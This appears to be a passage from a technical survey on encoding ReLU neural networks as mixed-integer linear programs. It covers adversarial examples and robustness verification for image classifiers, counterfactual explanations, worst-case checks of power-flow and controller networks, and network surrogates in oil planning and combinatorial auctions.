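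Some unusual inputs are impossible, and a test can exclude them. The reason for excluding an input should come from physics or how the system works, rather than its absence from the data. For example, if two sensors measure the same temperature, a constraint can require their readings to be close. But if one sensor could fail, the test should allow the readings to differ.

The joint hull is particularly unsuitable for safety tests because it excludes any output more extreme than those already observed. The other restrictions can still help to rank the findings. A tester can first search the full input set, then repeat the search near the data to see whether a failure also occurs there. A proof for the full set also holds for the smaller one, but not vice versa.

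## Testing and explaining image classifiers

Researchers tried many of these methods first on classifiers of small images, where a person can see whether an optimal input makes sense. They used the solver to find inputs that cause errors, to measure how common such inputs are, and to learn what a network responds to.

### The input that excites a neuron most

Fischetti and Jo trained a network on the MNIST digits, with pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network had three hidden layers of eight neurons and ten outputs, one per digit, and it classified 93.04% of the test images correctly. For each hidden neuron, they used the solver to find the image that maximises its output. Every search finished within a second with tightened neuron bounds, and took more than ten times as long without them.

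Researchers had previously used gradient ascent to look for images that maximise a neuron's activation, hoping to see what the neuron detects. If the result looked like noise, the search might have stopped at a poor local optimum, and Fischetti and Jo's own gradient method often failed to activate the neuron at all. Their solver's images are provably optimal but also showed no recognisable pattern, so a poor search can't be the reason. The reason must lie in the neurons or in the range of images the solver could choose from.

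Finding the best image for a first-layer neuron does not require a solver. The pre-activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. Many pixels near the border of MNIST images are black in every training example. Training adjusts a first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, so the weights on these border pixels keep their random starting values unless training also penalises large weights. The best image still makes white every border pixel whose weight happens to be positive.

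Suppose a neuron detects a stroke through 20 pixels with weights of 1, while 300 border pixels have random weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The best image contains the stroke and about 150 white specks. The specks supply 15 of the total activation of 35 and dominate the picture, although real digits never contain them. A neuron with a meaningless best image can therefore respond to something sensible in real digits.

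A clear image can mislead too, because it shows only one way to activate the neuron. In the running example, h3 reaches its maximum of 0.5 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone who saw only (1, 0) might conclude that the neuron responds to a large x1, when it responds to the distance between the two inputs. Requiring z2 = 1 and solving again would reveal (0, 1).

Restricting the set of inputs usually makes the answer easier to interpret. One can limit the number of white pixels, as described below, or start from a real digit and look for the small change that raises the neuron's output most. The lack of patterns may also be partly due to the network's small size. With only eight neurons per layer for ten digits, each neuron probably helps to recognise several digits. Fischetti and Jo claim the lack of patterns only for their own network.

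### The smallest change that fools the network

In their second experiment, Fischetti and Jo took correctly classified digits and looked for the smallest total change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The wrong digit was always five away from the true one, so the network had to classify a 0 as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. Changing two or three pixels was often enough, and limiting the change to 0.2 per pixel spread it over more of the image.

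The L1 objective explains both results. Within one linear region, each pixel affects the wrong digit's lead at a constant rate, so the total change is smallest when the solver changes the most effective pixel as far as possible before changing the next. Suppose the lead must rise by 1.5. Changing one pixel from black to white raises it by 1.0, another by 0.6, and many others by 0.3 each. The solver changes the first pixel fully and the second by 0.83, for a total of 1.83. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel, these two raise the lead by only 0.32, so the solver must change 20 more pixels, and the total change rises to 4.33.

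Aftabi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 to compare encodings, using a 4 that had to become a 9. For a network with 70 hidden neurons, the solver found the optimum in 4 to 22 seconds with every encoding they ran. For a network with 496 hidden neurons, it did not finish within 30 minutes with any of them. The linear relaxation had an optimum of zero for both networks, which means the relaxed constraints already allowed the unchanged 4 to be classified as a 9. On the larger network, the solver sometimes found a valid image, but its proven bound was still zero when time ran out.

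The smallest total change for the 70-neuron network was 44.10. If pixels range from 0 to 1, this requires altering at least 45 of them, compared with two or three in Fischetti and Jo's result. Aftabi and colleagues do not discuss the difference. One image and one network are too few to say which result is typical.

### What counts as a misclassification

Both groups required the wrong digit's output to be at least 1.2 times every other output. Gambella and colleagues object that a solution to the optimisation model is not guaranteed to be an adversarial example, and that an adversarial example may exist even when the model has no solution. The second problem arises because the rule excludes images on which the wrong digit leads by less than 20%.

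The first problem arises when every output is zero. Fischetti and Jo's equations apply a ReLU to the output layer as well, so no output can be negative but all ten can be zero. Such an image satisfies the rule, since 0 ≥ 1.2 × 0, although the wrong digit's output is no higher than the others. If reducing every output to zero takes a smaller change to the image than giving the wrong digit the highest output, the solver will choose the smaller change. Fischetti and Jo do not report whether this happened.

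The networks that Aftabi and colleagues tested have a linear last layer, so their outputs can be negative. As explained earlier, an image can then satisfy the rule even when another digit has a higher output.

A sound condition compares the outputs with each other. For class d to win, yd ≥ yj must hold for every other class j. For any misclassification, yj ≥ yi must hold for at least one wrong class j, where i is the correct class. Solvers cannot enforce strict inequalities, so these conditions also accept ties. This is safe for proofs, because if no permitted image satisfies the second condition, the correct class always has the strictly highest output.

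To find an actual adversarial example, one can add a small margin m and require yj ≥ yi + m. The smallest change that meets this requirement is an upper limit on the change needed to cause an error, because it produces an image that the network misclassifies. The smallest change without the margin is a lower limit. If the two limits are close, the choice of margin hardly matters.

Gambella and colleagues propose a single condition that covers all the wrong classes:

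Σ(j ≠ i) ReLU(yj − yi) > ν

Here ν is a small positive number. The sum is positive exactly when at least one wrong class scores higher than the correct one. For ten classes, the sum adds nine ReLUs to the model, each of which may need a binary variable.

They also criticise Tjeng and colleagues for saying only that the predicted class must be "different from" the correct one. That is true of the minimum-change problem. But for changes of a fixed maximum size, Tjeng and colleagues do write out the inequality, in which the correct class's output is smaller than the largest of the others, and they encode that maximum exactly.

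### Measuring robustness from both sides

A single adversarial example shows that a classifier can fail, but not how often. Tjeng and colleagues therefore measured the adversarial error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some permitted change. The remaining images are robust, meaning that no permitted change causes an error.

Each successful attack identifies a vulnerable image and so lowers the upper limit on the share of images that are robust, while each proof of robustness raises the lower limit. An exact solver finds both attacks and proofs, so with enough time the two limits meet at the true share.

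Tjeng and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand small changes to images, using digits from MNIST and small colour photos from CIFAR-10. They limited the solver, Gurobi, to 20 minutes per image. They compared the results with projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that takes gradient steps while staying within the permitted changes, and with the best proofs available at the time, which used faster but looser methods. The table gives percentages of the test images.

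| Classifier | Largest change per pixel | PGD finds an error | Solver finds an error | Solver cannot rule out an error | Earlier proofs cannot rule out an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 48.98 | 62.49 |
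| Digits, one layer of 500 neurons | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 34.77 |
| Photos, convolutional | 2/255 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 50.20 | 53.59 |
| Photos, residual | 8/255 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.52 |

For the first four classifiers, the solver reached a definite answer for every image, which nobody had done before for an MNIST classifier with this kind of limit. A full test set took about 10 hours on eight processor cores.

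Attacks and earlier proofs left more images undecided as the permitted change grew. With a permitted change of 0.1, they left 1.7% of the images undecided. At 0.4, they showed only that between 37.5% and 60.8% of the images were robust. The solver found the exact figure, 51.0%, which means that the attack, PGD, had missed about one in five of the vulnerable images.

The solver did much worse on the network with one layer of 500 neurons. It ran out of time on 16% of the images, so the adversarial error could be anywhere between 14.36% and 30.81%. When the researchers set the smallest 80% of the hidden layer's weights and 25% of the output layer's weights to zero, the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The error on unchanged images barely rose, from 4.18% to 4.22%. But the narrower range applies to the altered network, which may be slightly more vulnerable than the original.

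A slower solver also gives a wider range, but the range is still correct. For the first classifier in the table, the open-source solver Cbc placed the adversarial error between 4.30% and 4.82%, and GLPK placed it between 3.50% and 7.30%. Both ranges contain Gurobi's exact figure of 4.38%.

### Which errors attacks miss

Tjeng and colleagues also computed the distance from each vulnerable digit to the nearest misclassified image, measured by the largest change to any pixel. With one random start per image, PGD almost always succeeded when this distance was small. Its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the permitted limit.

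A likely reason is that when the nearest error is only just within the limit, misclassified images fill a small part of the permitted set, so few starting points lead to them. More starts would find more errors, but the difficulty would remain. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the limit. The network would appear to withstand PGD but still be vulnerable.

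Fast proof methods, by contrast, underestimated the distance to the nearest error. On two ordinary digit classifiers, with two and three layers of 20 neurons, the best method guaranteed less than half the true distance, averaged over 100 images. A network that withstands changes of 0.1 per pixel might therefore be guaranteed only against changes of less than 0.05. The shortfall was larger for the deeper network. These methods do better on networks trained with the same proof method in mind, so this comparison puts them at a disadvantage.

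Even an exact figure covers only the changes the user has allowed. A limit of 0.1 per pixel excludes Fischetti and Jo's adversarial examples, which change two or three pixels by large amounts. A classifier could be fully robust under that limit and still fail when a single pixel turns white. Tjeng and colleagues consider it an open problem to define the changes that leave an image looking the same to people. Their verifier can handle some other changes, such as filtering the image, if linear constraints can describe the resulting set of images.

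### Why most images need little search

Fischetti and Jo's solver had trouble with 70 hidden neurons, while Tjeng and colleagues analysed a photo classifier with 107,496 ReLUs and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. Much of the difference comes from the input set. Fischetti and Jo let every pixel take any value, whereas Tjeng and colleagues allowed only small changes to each image, which leaves most neurons stable. On average, 1,906 of the photo classifier's ReLUs were unstable, less than 2% of the total.

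The bounds also ruled out many wrong answers before the search began. If the upper bound on one digit's output is below the lower bound on another's, the first digit cannot have the highest output and the solver can ignore it. For the convolutional digit classifier at a limit of 0.1, this eliminated 6.6 digits on average. The solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching.

Tjeng and colleagues tested how much the running time depended on the bounds. Their full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed bounds for the whole range of pixel values instead of the neighbourhood of each image. It rose to 4,598 seconds when they replaced the separate constants −L and U with the larger of the two.

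The training method also made a large difference. A second digit classifier had the same layers and 4,804 ReLUs, but it was trained with adversarial examples from PGD instead of a proven limit on the worst-case loss. On average, it had 546 unstable ReLUs instead of 121, and the solver took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5.

Specialised verifiers have since taken over much of this work, as the 2026 competition results showed, but the MILP encoding can still be improved. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite optimisation models so that they solve faster. The language model proposes new versions of the program that builds the constraints, Gurobi solves sample problems with each version, and the fastest versions become the basis for further changes. The language model also receives solver statistics, such as the quality of the relaxation, to help it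 identify what is slow.

In one test, Yuan and colleagues compared their new versions with Tjeng and colleagues' encoding on network verification. On 100 hard problems with a limit of 10 minutes each, the best new version solved 86 instead of 71 and cut the geometric mean time from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds. The geometric mean gives less weight to the slowest problems than an ordinary average does. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their results with specialised verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

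They checked each new version by comparing its optimal values with known ones on the sample problems. This can expose an incorrect encoding but does not prove the encoding correct for other networks, so a person should derive or prove any new constraint before relying on it.

### The few pixels that raise a class's score

Limiting the number of white or grey pixels removes much of the noise from an optimal image. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist, 2023) searches for the image that maximises the score of a chosen class with at most k nonzero pixels. This constraint is the earlier limit on how many entries change, applied to an all-black reference image. The best images for the digits 0 and 1 were easier to recognise with a limit of 20 pixels than with 10.

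They describe this as maximising the network's confidence, but they maximise the raw score, and as explained earlier, the input with the highest score for a class need not have the highest probability. Their constraints also don't require the chosen class i to have the highest score. A simple alternative is to maximise t subject to t ≤ yi − yj for every other class j, which finds the largest lead over the strongest competitor and needs no further binary variables.

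The images also leave out evidence from dark areas, because the solver does not select a pixel if making it white would lower the class's score. For example, a network may recognise a 0 partly by its dark centre, but the selected pixels would show only the ring.

Zhao and Tsay's group mainly wanted to know which pixels a classifier needs. They solved the problem for each of the ten classes in turn and did not count a pixel again when a later class reused it. They then trained new networks on only the selected pixels, 50 or 100 of the original 784. In some runs they divided the image into a grid and required about the same number of selected pixels in every cell.

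The table shows accuracy for networks with two layers of 20 neurons. The clothing images come from Fashion MNIST. The "brightest" method chooses the pixels with the highest average value in the training images, and the "largest weights" method chooses those with the largest total weights in the first layer.

| Images and pixels used | Solver | Random | Brightest | Largest weights | All 784 pixels |
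|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 50 | 86.6% | 77.4% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits, 100 | 91.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| Clothing, 50 | 77.9% | 77.2% | 49.6% | 73.8% | 86.3% |
| Clothing, 100 | 82.3% | 80.6% | 58.4% | 80.3% | 86.3% |

This comparison favours the solver, because its column gives the best of several settings while the random column gives an average over five selections. On clothing, the solver's advantage over random pixels is small. On digits, its advantage over the two simple rules depends on the grid. Without the grid, the solver's 50 pixels gave an accuracy of at most 80.6%, no better than the brightest pixels or those with the largest weights. Zhao and colleagues did not apply the grid to the other methods, so spreading the pixels out may account for most of the gain.

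Networks with fewer inputs were harder to fool. For each of 100 digits, the researchers found the smallest limit on the change per pixel that let a randomly chosen wrong class score at least as high as the correct one. This limit averaged 0.101 with all the pixels and 0.161 with 50. An attacker can affect the network only through the pixels it receives, so when there are fewer, each must change more. Using only 50 pixels also lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

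On a laptop, Gurobi took less than 15 seconds per problem for 100 pixels and a network with two layers of 20 neurons.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed the network's decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly larger deposit would have got the loan approved. Finding the smallest such change is almost the same problem as finding an adversarial example, except that the person must be able to make the change.

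Let r be the applicant's data and dj the size of the change to entry j, modelled as in the L1 limit described earlier. The solver minimises w1·d1 + … + wn·dn, where the weights wj reflect how hard each entry is to change. Besides the network itself, the constraints are:

- the network's score is at least the threshold for approval
- xj = rj for entries that cannot change, such as place of birth
- xj ≥ rj for entries that can only increase, such as age

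Suppose the running example gives an applicant's score as 2·h3 − x1, and approval requires a score of at least 0.2. An applicant at (0.2, 0.6) scores −0.2. If changes to the two inputs are weighted equally, the smallest change that secures approval is to reduce x1 to 0, which raises the score to exactly 0.2. If x1 cannot change, x2 has to rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

If approval required a score of 0.5 instead, changing x2 alone would not be enough, because the score cannot exceed 0.4 while x1 is 0.2. An exact solver can prove this, and using one also avoids telling the applicant to make a larger change than necessary.

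The smallest change may still be poor advice. It may lead to a combination of values that no real applicant has, though the restrictions from the previous section can help prevent this. The solver also treats the entries as independent unless the user links them, but someone who works more hours to raise their income may have to give up a course that also counts towards the score.

Fischetti and Jo's changes to two or three pixels are formally counterfactual explanations, but they explain little because a person still sees the original digit. To learn how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9, one can require the changed image to stay close to real 9s, for example by restricting it to their convex hull. The change will then be larger, but it is more likely to look like the stroke missing from the 4 than like stray specks.

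## Worst cases and best decisions in engineering and planning

A power line is either overloaded or not, whereas people may disagree about whether a changed digit still looks like a 4. When linear equations can express a system's limits, a MILP can include them alongside the network and find the input for which the network's output violates those limits the most. Engineers and economists also use the encoding to make decisions, with networks representing processes or preferences that they cannot write down.

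### Predicting generator settings

Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting electricity demand at the lowest cost without overloading any generator or line. Grid operators solve it repeatedly as demand and generation change. A trained network can predict the solution about 100 times faster than an ordinary solver, but its predictions are not guaranteed to stay within the generator and line limits.

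Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used a MILP to find the largest breach. Their networks receive the demand at every load and predict the output of every generator except one. This last generator sits at the slack bus (a bus is a point where lines, loads and generators meet) and supplies whatever demand the others leave unmet. The solver chooses the demands, subject to these constraints:

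- each demand lies between 60% and 100% of its maximum
- the network's equations, in the big-M encoding, give the predicted outputs
- all the outputs together equal the total demand, which determines the slack generator's output
- each line's flow is a weighted sum of the outputs and demands

For generators, the objective is the largest amount by which any output exceeds its upper limit or falls below its lower limit. For lines, it is the largest amount by which any flow, in either direction, exceeds the line's limit. Each objective is a maximum of linear expressions, so encoding it requires a few extra binary variables, as in max pooling.

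A grid with one load and two generators can be worked by hand. Demand d is between 60 and 100 MW. Generator A is cheap and can supply up to 80 MW, and the more expensive generator B covers the rest. The best plan runs A at d or 80 MW, whichever is smaller. Suppose a badly fitted network predicts an output of 36 + 0.5d MW for A. At d = 100, the prediction is 86 MW, which exceeds A's limit by 6 MW. At d = 60, it is 66 MW, so B would have to produce −6 MW. Both worst cases lie at the ends of the range. If the network were tested only at 65, 75, 85 and 95 MW, the largest breach found would be 3.5 MW.

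### Sampled and proven worst cases

Venzke and colleagues studied seven standard grids. For each grid, they solved 100,000 random demand patterns and trained five networks, each with three layers of 50 neurons and 80% of the weights set to zero. The table compares the largest breach in the samples with the largest the MILP found. Both are in megawatts and averaged over the five networks.

| Buses | Loads | Generators, sampled | Generators, MILP | Lines, sampled | Lines, MILP |
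|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On average, the MILP's worst case was 6.7 times the worst case found by sampling. For the 118-bus grid, the largest generator breach averaged 8 MW over the test samples and reached 149 MW in the worst sample. The MILP found a breach of 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, it found that no permitted demand overloads a line.

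Random samples miss such cases because they rarely push many loads to an extreme at once. If the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid were equal in size and varied independently, total demand would be between 76% and 84% of its maximum in more than 99.9% of samples, but the solver can set every load to 60% or to 100%. Total demand matters because the slack generator absorbs the mismatch between predicted output and demand. The slack generator had the worst generator breach in 18 of the 35 networks, and the most overloaded line was directly connected to the slack bus in 24 of them.

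The calculations were quick. On a laptop, tightening the neuron bounds took 3.4 minutes on average and solving the MILPs took 1.4 minutes.

These answers hold for the modelled grid as well as the network, because the MILP includes the grid's equations. A surrogate's best input, by contrast, needs a separate check against the true function. Venzke and colleagues used the direct-current (DC) approximation, which treats voltage magnitudes as constant and so makes line flows linear in generation and demand. If an operator applied the network's settings at the demand the solver found, the modelled line would carry exactly the reported overload. A real grid follows nonlinear equations, so the actual overload could differ.

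Venzke and colleagues weakened the proof by removing, before solving, the activation variables of every neuron that was always active or always inactive on the samples, 56.5% of the total. Samples cannot prove that a neuron never switches, and the worst demands lie at the edge of the input set, where samples are scarce. If one of these neurons switches there, the MILP no longer matches the network and may miss a larger breach. Removing the variables only of neurons whose computed bounds prove that they never switch would avoid this risk.

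### Distance from the best plan

The same study examined how far the predicted settings can be from the optimal ones. The optimal settings are the solution to another optimisation problem, so the MILP has to represent that solution. For a linear program, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions can replace the problem, because these equations and inequalities hold only at an optimum.

In the two-generator example, the conditions require that either A is at its limit or B is off. A binary variable r encodes this through the constraints A ≥ 80r and B ≤ 20r, together with A + B = d and the generators' own limits. When r = 1, A must produce 80 MW, and when r = 0, B must produce nothing. The solver can then maximise the difference between the prediction, 36 + 0.5d, and the optimal A. The maximum is 6 MW, at either end of the range of d.

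In a real grid, every generator limit and line limit adds a binary variable of this kind. Venzke and colleagues solved these problems for the five smallest grids, but the two largest were unfinished after three hours. The 118-bus grid took 25.6 minutes, and a generator's predicted setting there could differ from the optimal one by 266% of its permitted range. The predicted plan cost more than the optimal plan by at most 1.6% of the cost at full demand. This is weak reassurance, because a plan that breaks the limits can be cheaper than any valid plan.

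### Training against the worst case

Training a network on a wider range of demands than it will face in use reduces its worst errors. On three of the grids, Venzke and colleagues kept the networks trained on demands of 60% to 100% but searched for worst cases only between 68% and 92%. All the worst cases fell to less than a fifth of their original size. In the two-generator example, the breach falls from 6 to 2 MW. However, extending the training range upwards is difficult, because the power flow problem often has no solution at demands above 100%, so there is no correct answer for the network to learn.

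In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) instead changed the training loss by adding a penalty for violating the KKT conditions, which include the generator and line limits. Computing the penalty does not require the correct answer, so they could also apply it at 50,000 random demand patterns they had not solved. They then used the MILP to measure the worst case. The table gives the largest breaches in megawatts for networks with three layers of 20 neurons.

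| Buses | Generators, ordinary training | Generators, with penalty | Lines, ordinary training | Lines, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 365 | 133 | 146 | 54 |
| 118 | 572 | 209 | 252 | 95 |
| 162 | 1,725 | 696 | 1,224 | 475 |

Every worst case fell by 60% to 64%. Part of this reduction may come from selection, because Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several weights for the penalty and reported the ones with the smallest worst generator breach. Training took almost three times as long, and the average prediction error on the 118-bus grid rose from 0.68% to 1.24%. They write that the worst-case excess cost improved on all three grids, but their own results for the 162-bus grid show it rising from 58% to 69%.

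The penalty still applies only at sampled demands, which may never include the worst one. In 2022, the same two researchers put the MILP inside the training loop. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced the worst breaches but required several networks and a computationally intensive optimisation at every step, which made it too slow for large networks.

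### When the grid equations are nonlinear

Alternating-current (AC) power flow lets voltages vary, so the power at a bus depends on products of voltages and currents. Adding these products to the MILP gives a mixed-integer problem with quadratic constraints, which is often intractable. Giraud and colleagues therefore used linear bound propagation to compute upper limits on the maximum instead of finding it exactly.

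The network predicts the voltage at every bus as two numbers. Currents are linear in these voltages, so only the products and magnitudes of voltages and currents need to be bounded. In a more common design, the network predicts generator settings and a separate program reconstructs the voltages. That program works by repeated approximation, so bound propagation cannot pass through it.

For a product z = x·y, the bounds come from the ranges of its factors. If x is at least xL and y is at least yL, then (x − xL)(y − yL) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives:

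z ≥ xL·y + yL·x − xL·yL

Three similar inequalities complete the McCormick relaxation, which is accurate when the ranges of x and y are narrow. If both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the relaxation limits their product at x = y = 1 to between 0.99 and 1.01. If they lie between 0 and 2, the limits widen to 0 and 2. Giraud and colleagues therefore first trained the network to narrow the voltage and current bounds, and only later added penalties for generator output, which depends on their products.

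They approximated the magnitude of a quantity with components a and b, √(a² + b²), as the larger of |a| and |b| plus 0.414 times the smaller. This estimate is never too low and at most about 8% too high. For components 3 and 4, it gives 5.24 instead of 5.

The resulting limit on each breach is computed from the weights by a chain of simple operations, so training can reduce it by gradient steps like any other part of the loss. After training, Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to test whether a breach could exceed a given size, and tightened the limit by bisection. If the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last proven limit. The results are therefore valid upper limits, but some may be far above the true worst case.

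The table shows the largest voltage breach as a fraction of nominal voltage. The sampled values come from 5,000 test cases.

| Buses | Ordinary training, sampled | Ordinary training, proven limit | With penalty, sampled | With penalty, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

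For the 793-bus grid, the true worst breach is between 0.01 and 53 times the nominal voltage with ordinary training, and between 0.05 and 0.35 times with the penalty. These ranges overlap, so the penalty may have made the network safer or only easier to verify. An operator who needs a guarantee benefits either way, but a possible breach of 35% is still too large, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it might need to fall further. For the 57-bus grid, they proved that no permitted demand overloads a line.

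The penalty also increased training time for the 793-bus grid from 20 hours to 28. It made the loads implied by the predicted voltages match the requested loads less closely, and average agreement at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. Even so, the voltage networks were between about 6,800 and 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

### Controllers over one step

Networks can also replace a controller. In model predictive control, a computer measures the state of a system, such as its temperatures or positions, and calculates the best sequence of actions over the next several time steps. It applies the first action, measures again and repeats. The calculation can be too slow for a small device, so engineers train a network to imitate it.

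Sosnin and Tsay searched for the state in which such a network differs most from the original controller. The answer can help to prove stability, because the system remains stable under the network's control if the largest error is no bigger than a disturbance that the original controller is known to tolerate. Their MILP contains both the network and the KKT conditions of the calculation that the network imitates, as did the MILP for finding the distance from the best power plan.

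The system had four state variables and two controls, and the original controller planned nine steps ahead. For a network with six layers of ten neurons, the solver finished 67 of 100 problems within the one-hour limit using interval bounds and 73 using exact neuron bounds. For a network with one layer of 60 neurons, it finished 19 with interval bounds and 25 with exact bounds. Tighter bounds helped little because most of the difficulty came from the original controller's equations, which the neuron bounds do not affect.

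### Controllers over several steps

A small error at one step can grow at the next, so a safety check often has to cover several steps. Each step needs its own copy of the network, which receives a new state, so Sosnin and Tsay's 60-neuron controllers need up to 240 activation variables for four steps. The system's own equations are linear and add no binary variables:

next state = A·(current state) + B·(control)

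Loose bounds do much more harm over several steps. Suppose a system has a single state x between −1 and 1, and its next state is x + u. The controller sets u = −0.5x, which two ReLUs can represent as −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Each step halves the state, so after four steps it lies within 0.0625 of zero. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so its bound on the state grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. After four steps the bound is 5.06, which is 81 times too large.

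In Sosnin and Tsay's tests, the range of possible states also shrank from step to step with exact neuron bounds, as it should with a well-trained controller, but grew exponentially with every other method. For the six-layer controllers over four steps, the average gap between the relaxation's optimum and the true maximum was about 2,200,000% with interval bounds, 5,016% with bounds from ordinary linear programs and 40% with exact bounds.

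A four-step result can sometimes cover all later times. If every state the system can reach after four steps lies inside the original set of starting states, the same analysis applies to the next four steps, and so on. The states in between must also be safe. The conclusion depends on A and B being correct, so a real system with disturbances or nonlinear behaviour needs an extra margin.

### Planning oil production

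In planning and design, the network is usually a surrogate for the real system. Fang and Serra's list of applications up to 2026 includes designing turbine blades, allocating work to data centres and storing hydrogen underground. McDonald and colleagues use a network to predict a molecule's boiling point in their work on molecular design.

The oil production problem that Grimstad and Andersson studied shows why a network can be better than older ways of fitting a curve inside a MILP. Its ten networks predict quantities such as each well's production and the pressure lost in a pipeline. Linear equations connect the networks, and the solver searches for the best way to operate the whole system.

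The traditional method divides each input's range into intervals and interpolates between measured values. With ten intervals per input, a function needs at least 5,000 linear pieces for three inputs, 6.7 million for five, and 14.9 billion for seven. Interpolating between scattered points avoids the regular grid, but Grimstad and Andersson found this was not feasible for the oil problem either. A network's size does not have to grow in this way, because the user chooses the number of neurons, and training tends to put small linear regions where the function changes quickly and large ones elsewhere.

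The networks therefore gave a usable plan where interpolation could not, although the solver also needed the tightened bounds described earlier. The proof of optimality applies to the ten networks. Grimstad and Andersson aimed to make the networks accurate enough for a single optimisation, and did not go back to the true process to correct them at the chosen plan. Any optimisation bias would therefore carry over into the plan.

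### Allocating items in an auction

A combinatorial auction sells many items at once and lets bidders name a value for a bundle. This is useful when items are worth more together than separately, as with radio licences for neighbouring regions. Between 2008 and 2014, governments raised over $20 billion from more than 15 spectrum auctions of one combinatorial type. With 98 items there are 2⁹⁸ possible bundles, so no bidder can state a value for each.

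*Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Weissteiner and Seuken, 2019) uses neural networks to select which bundles of items to ask bidders about. A separate network for each bidder predicts the bidder's value for a bundle. It has one input per item, equal to 1 if the bundle contains the item and 0 otherwise. The auction follows the retraining loop described earlier, with the bidders supplying the true values. In each round, a MILP finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value, giving each item to at most one bidder. The auctioneer then asks each bidder for the value of the bundle they would receive. The rounds end when the allocation contains only bundles whose values the bidders have already reported.

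Suppose there are two items and two bidders. Bidder 1's network predicts a value of 2 for either item and 10 for both. Bidder 2's network predicts 6 for either item and 7 for both. The MILP gives both items to bidder 1, for a predicted total of 10. When asked, bidder 1 reports that the pair is worth only 7. After retraining, the best allocation gives one item to each bidder, for a predicted total of 8. If the bidders confirm their values of 2 and 6, this becomes the final allocation. The first allocation would have produced a total of 7.

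The final allocation uses only reported values, so the auctioneer may waste a question on an overestimated bundle, but it cannot win on its predicted value. Underestimated bundles are a greater problem, because the auctioneer may never ask about them. Practical auctions also limit the number of questions, for example to 500 per bidder.

Earlier auctions of this kind predicted values with support vector regression. When the regression captured only interactions between pairs of items, the solver could usually finish the optimisation within an hour. More flexible versions predicted well, but the solver always ran out of time. With ReLU networks, the MILP's size grows only linearly with the number of bidders and items, although solving time can grow much faster.

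The largest test has 98 items and ten bidders, so the allocation alone takes 980 binary variables. The networks add one for each neuron. For example, ten networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each would add 320, plus ten if the outputs also pass through ReLUs. Small networks are important because the auction solves such a problem hundreds of times, partly to calculate payments, which requires repeating the procedure leaving out each bidder in turn.

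Weissteiner and Seuken measured efficiency, the total value of the final allocation as a percentage of the highest possible total. In a simulated market with complex preferences, relatively small networks raised efficiency by 1.74 percentage points over the pairwise method. In large auctions, a gain of one or two points can be worth millions of dollars. In a simpler market that suited the pairwise method perfectly, the two methods did equally well, which supports Fang and Serra's advice to try a simpler model, such as linear regression, before training a network.

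These figures come from simulated bidders whose true values the researchers knew, so they could calculate efficiency exactly. Real bidders may misjudge their values or report them dishonestly, and checking the chosen bundles with them would not necessarily reveal this. Research on the method has continued. *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024), which presents a later auction design, cites work on networks whose predicted value never falls when a bidder receives more items.
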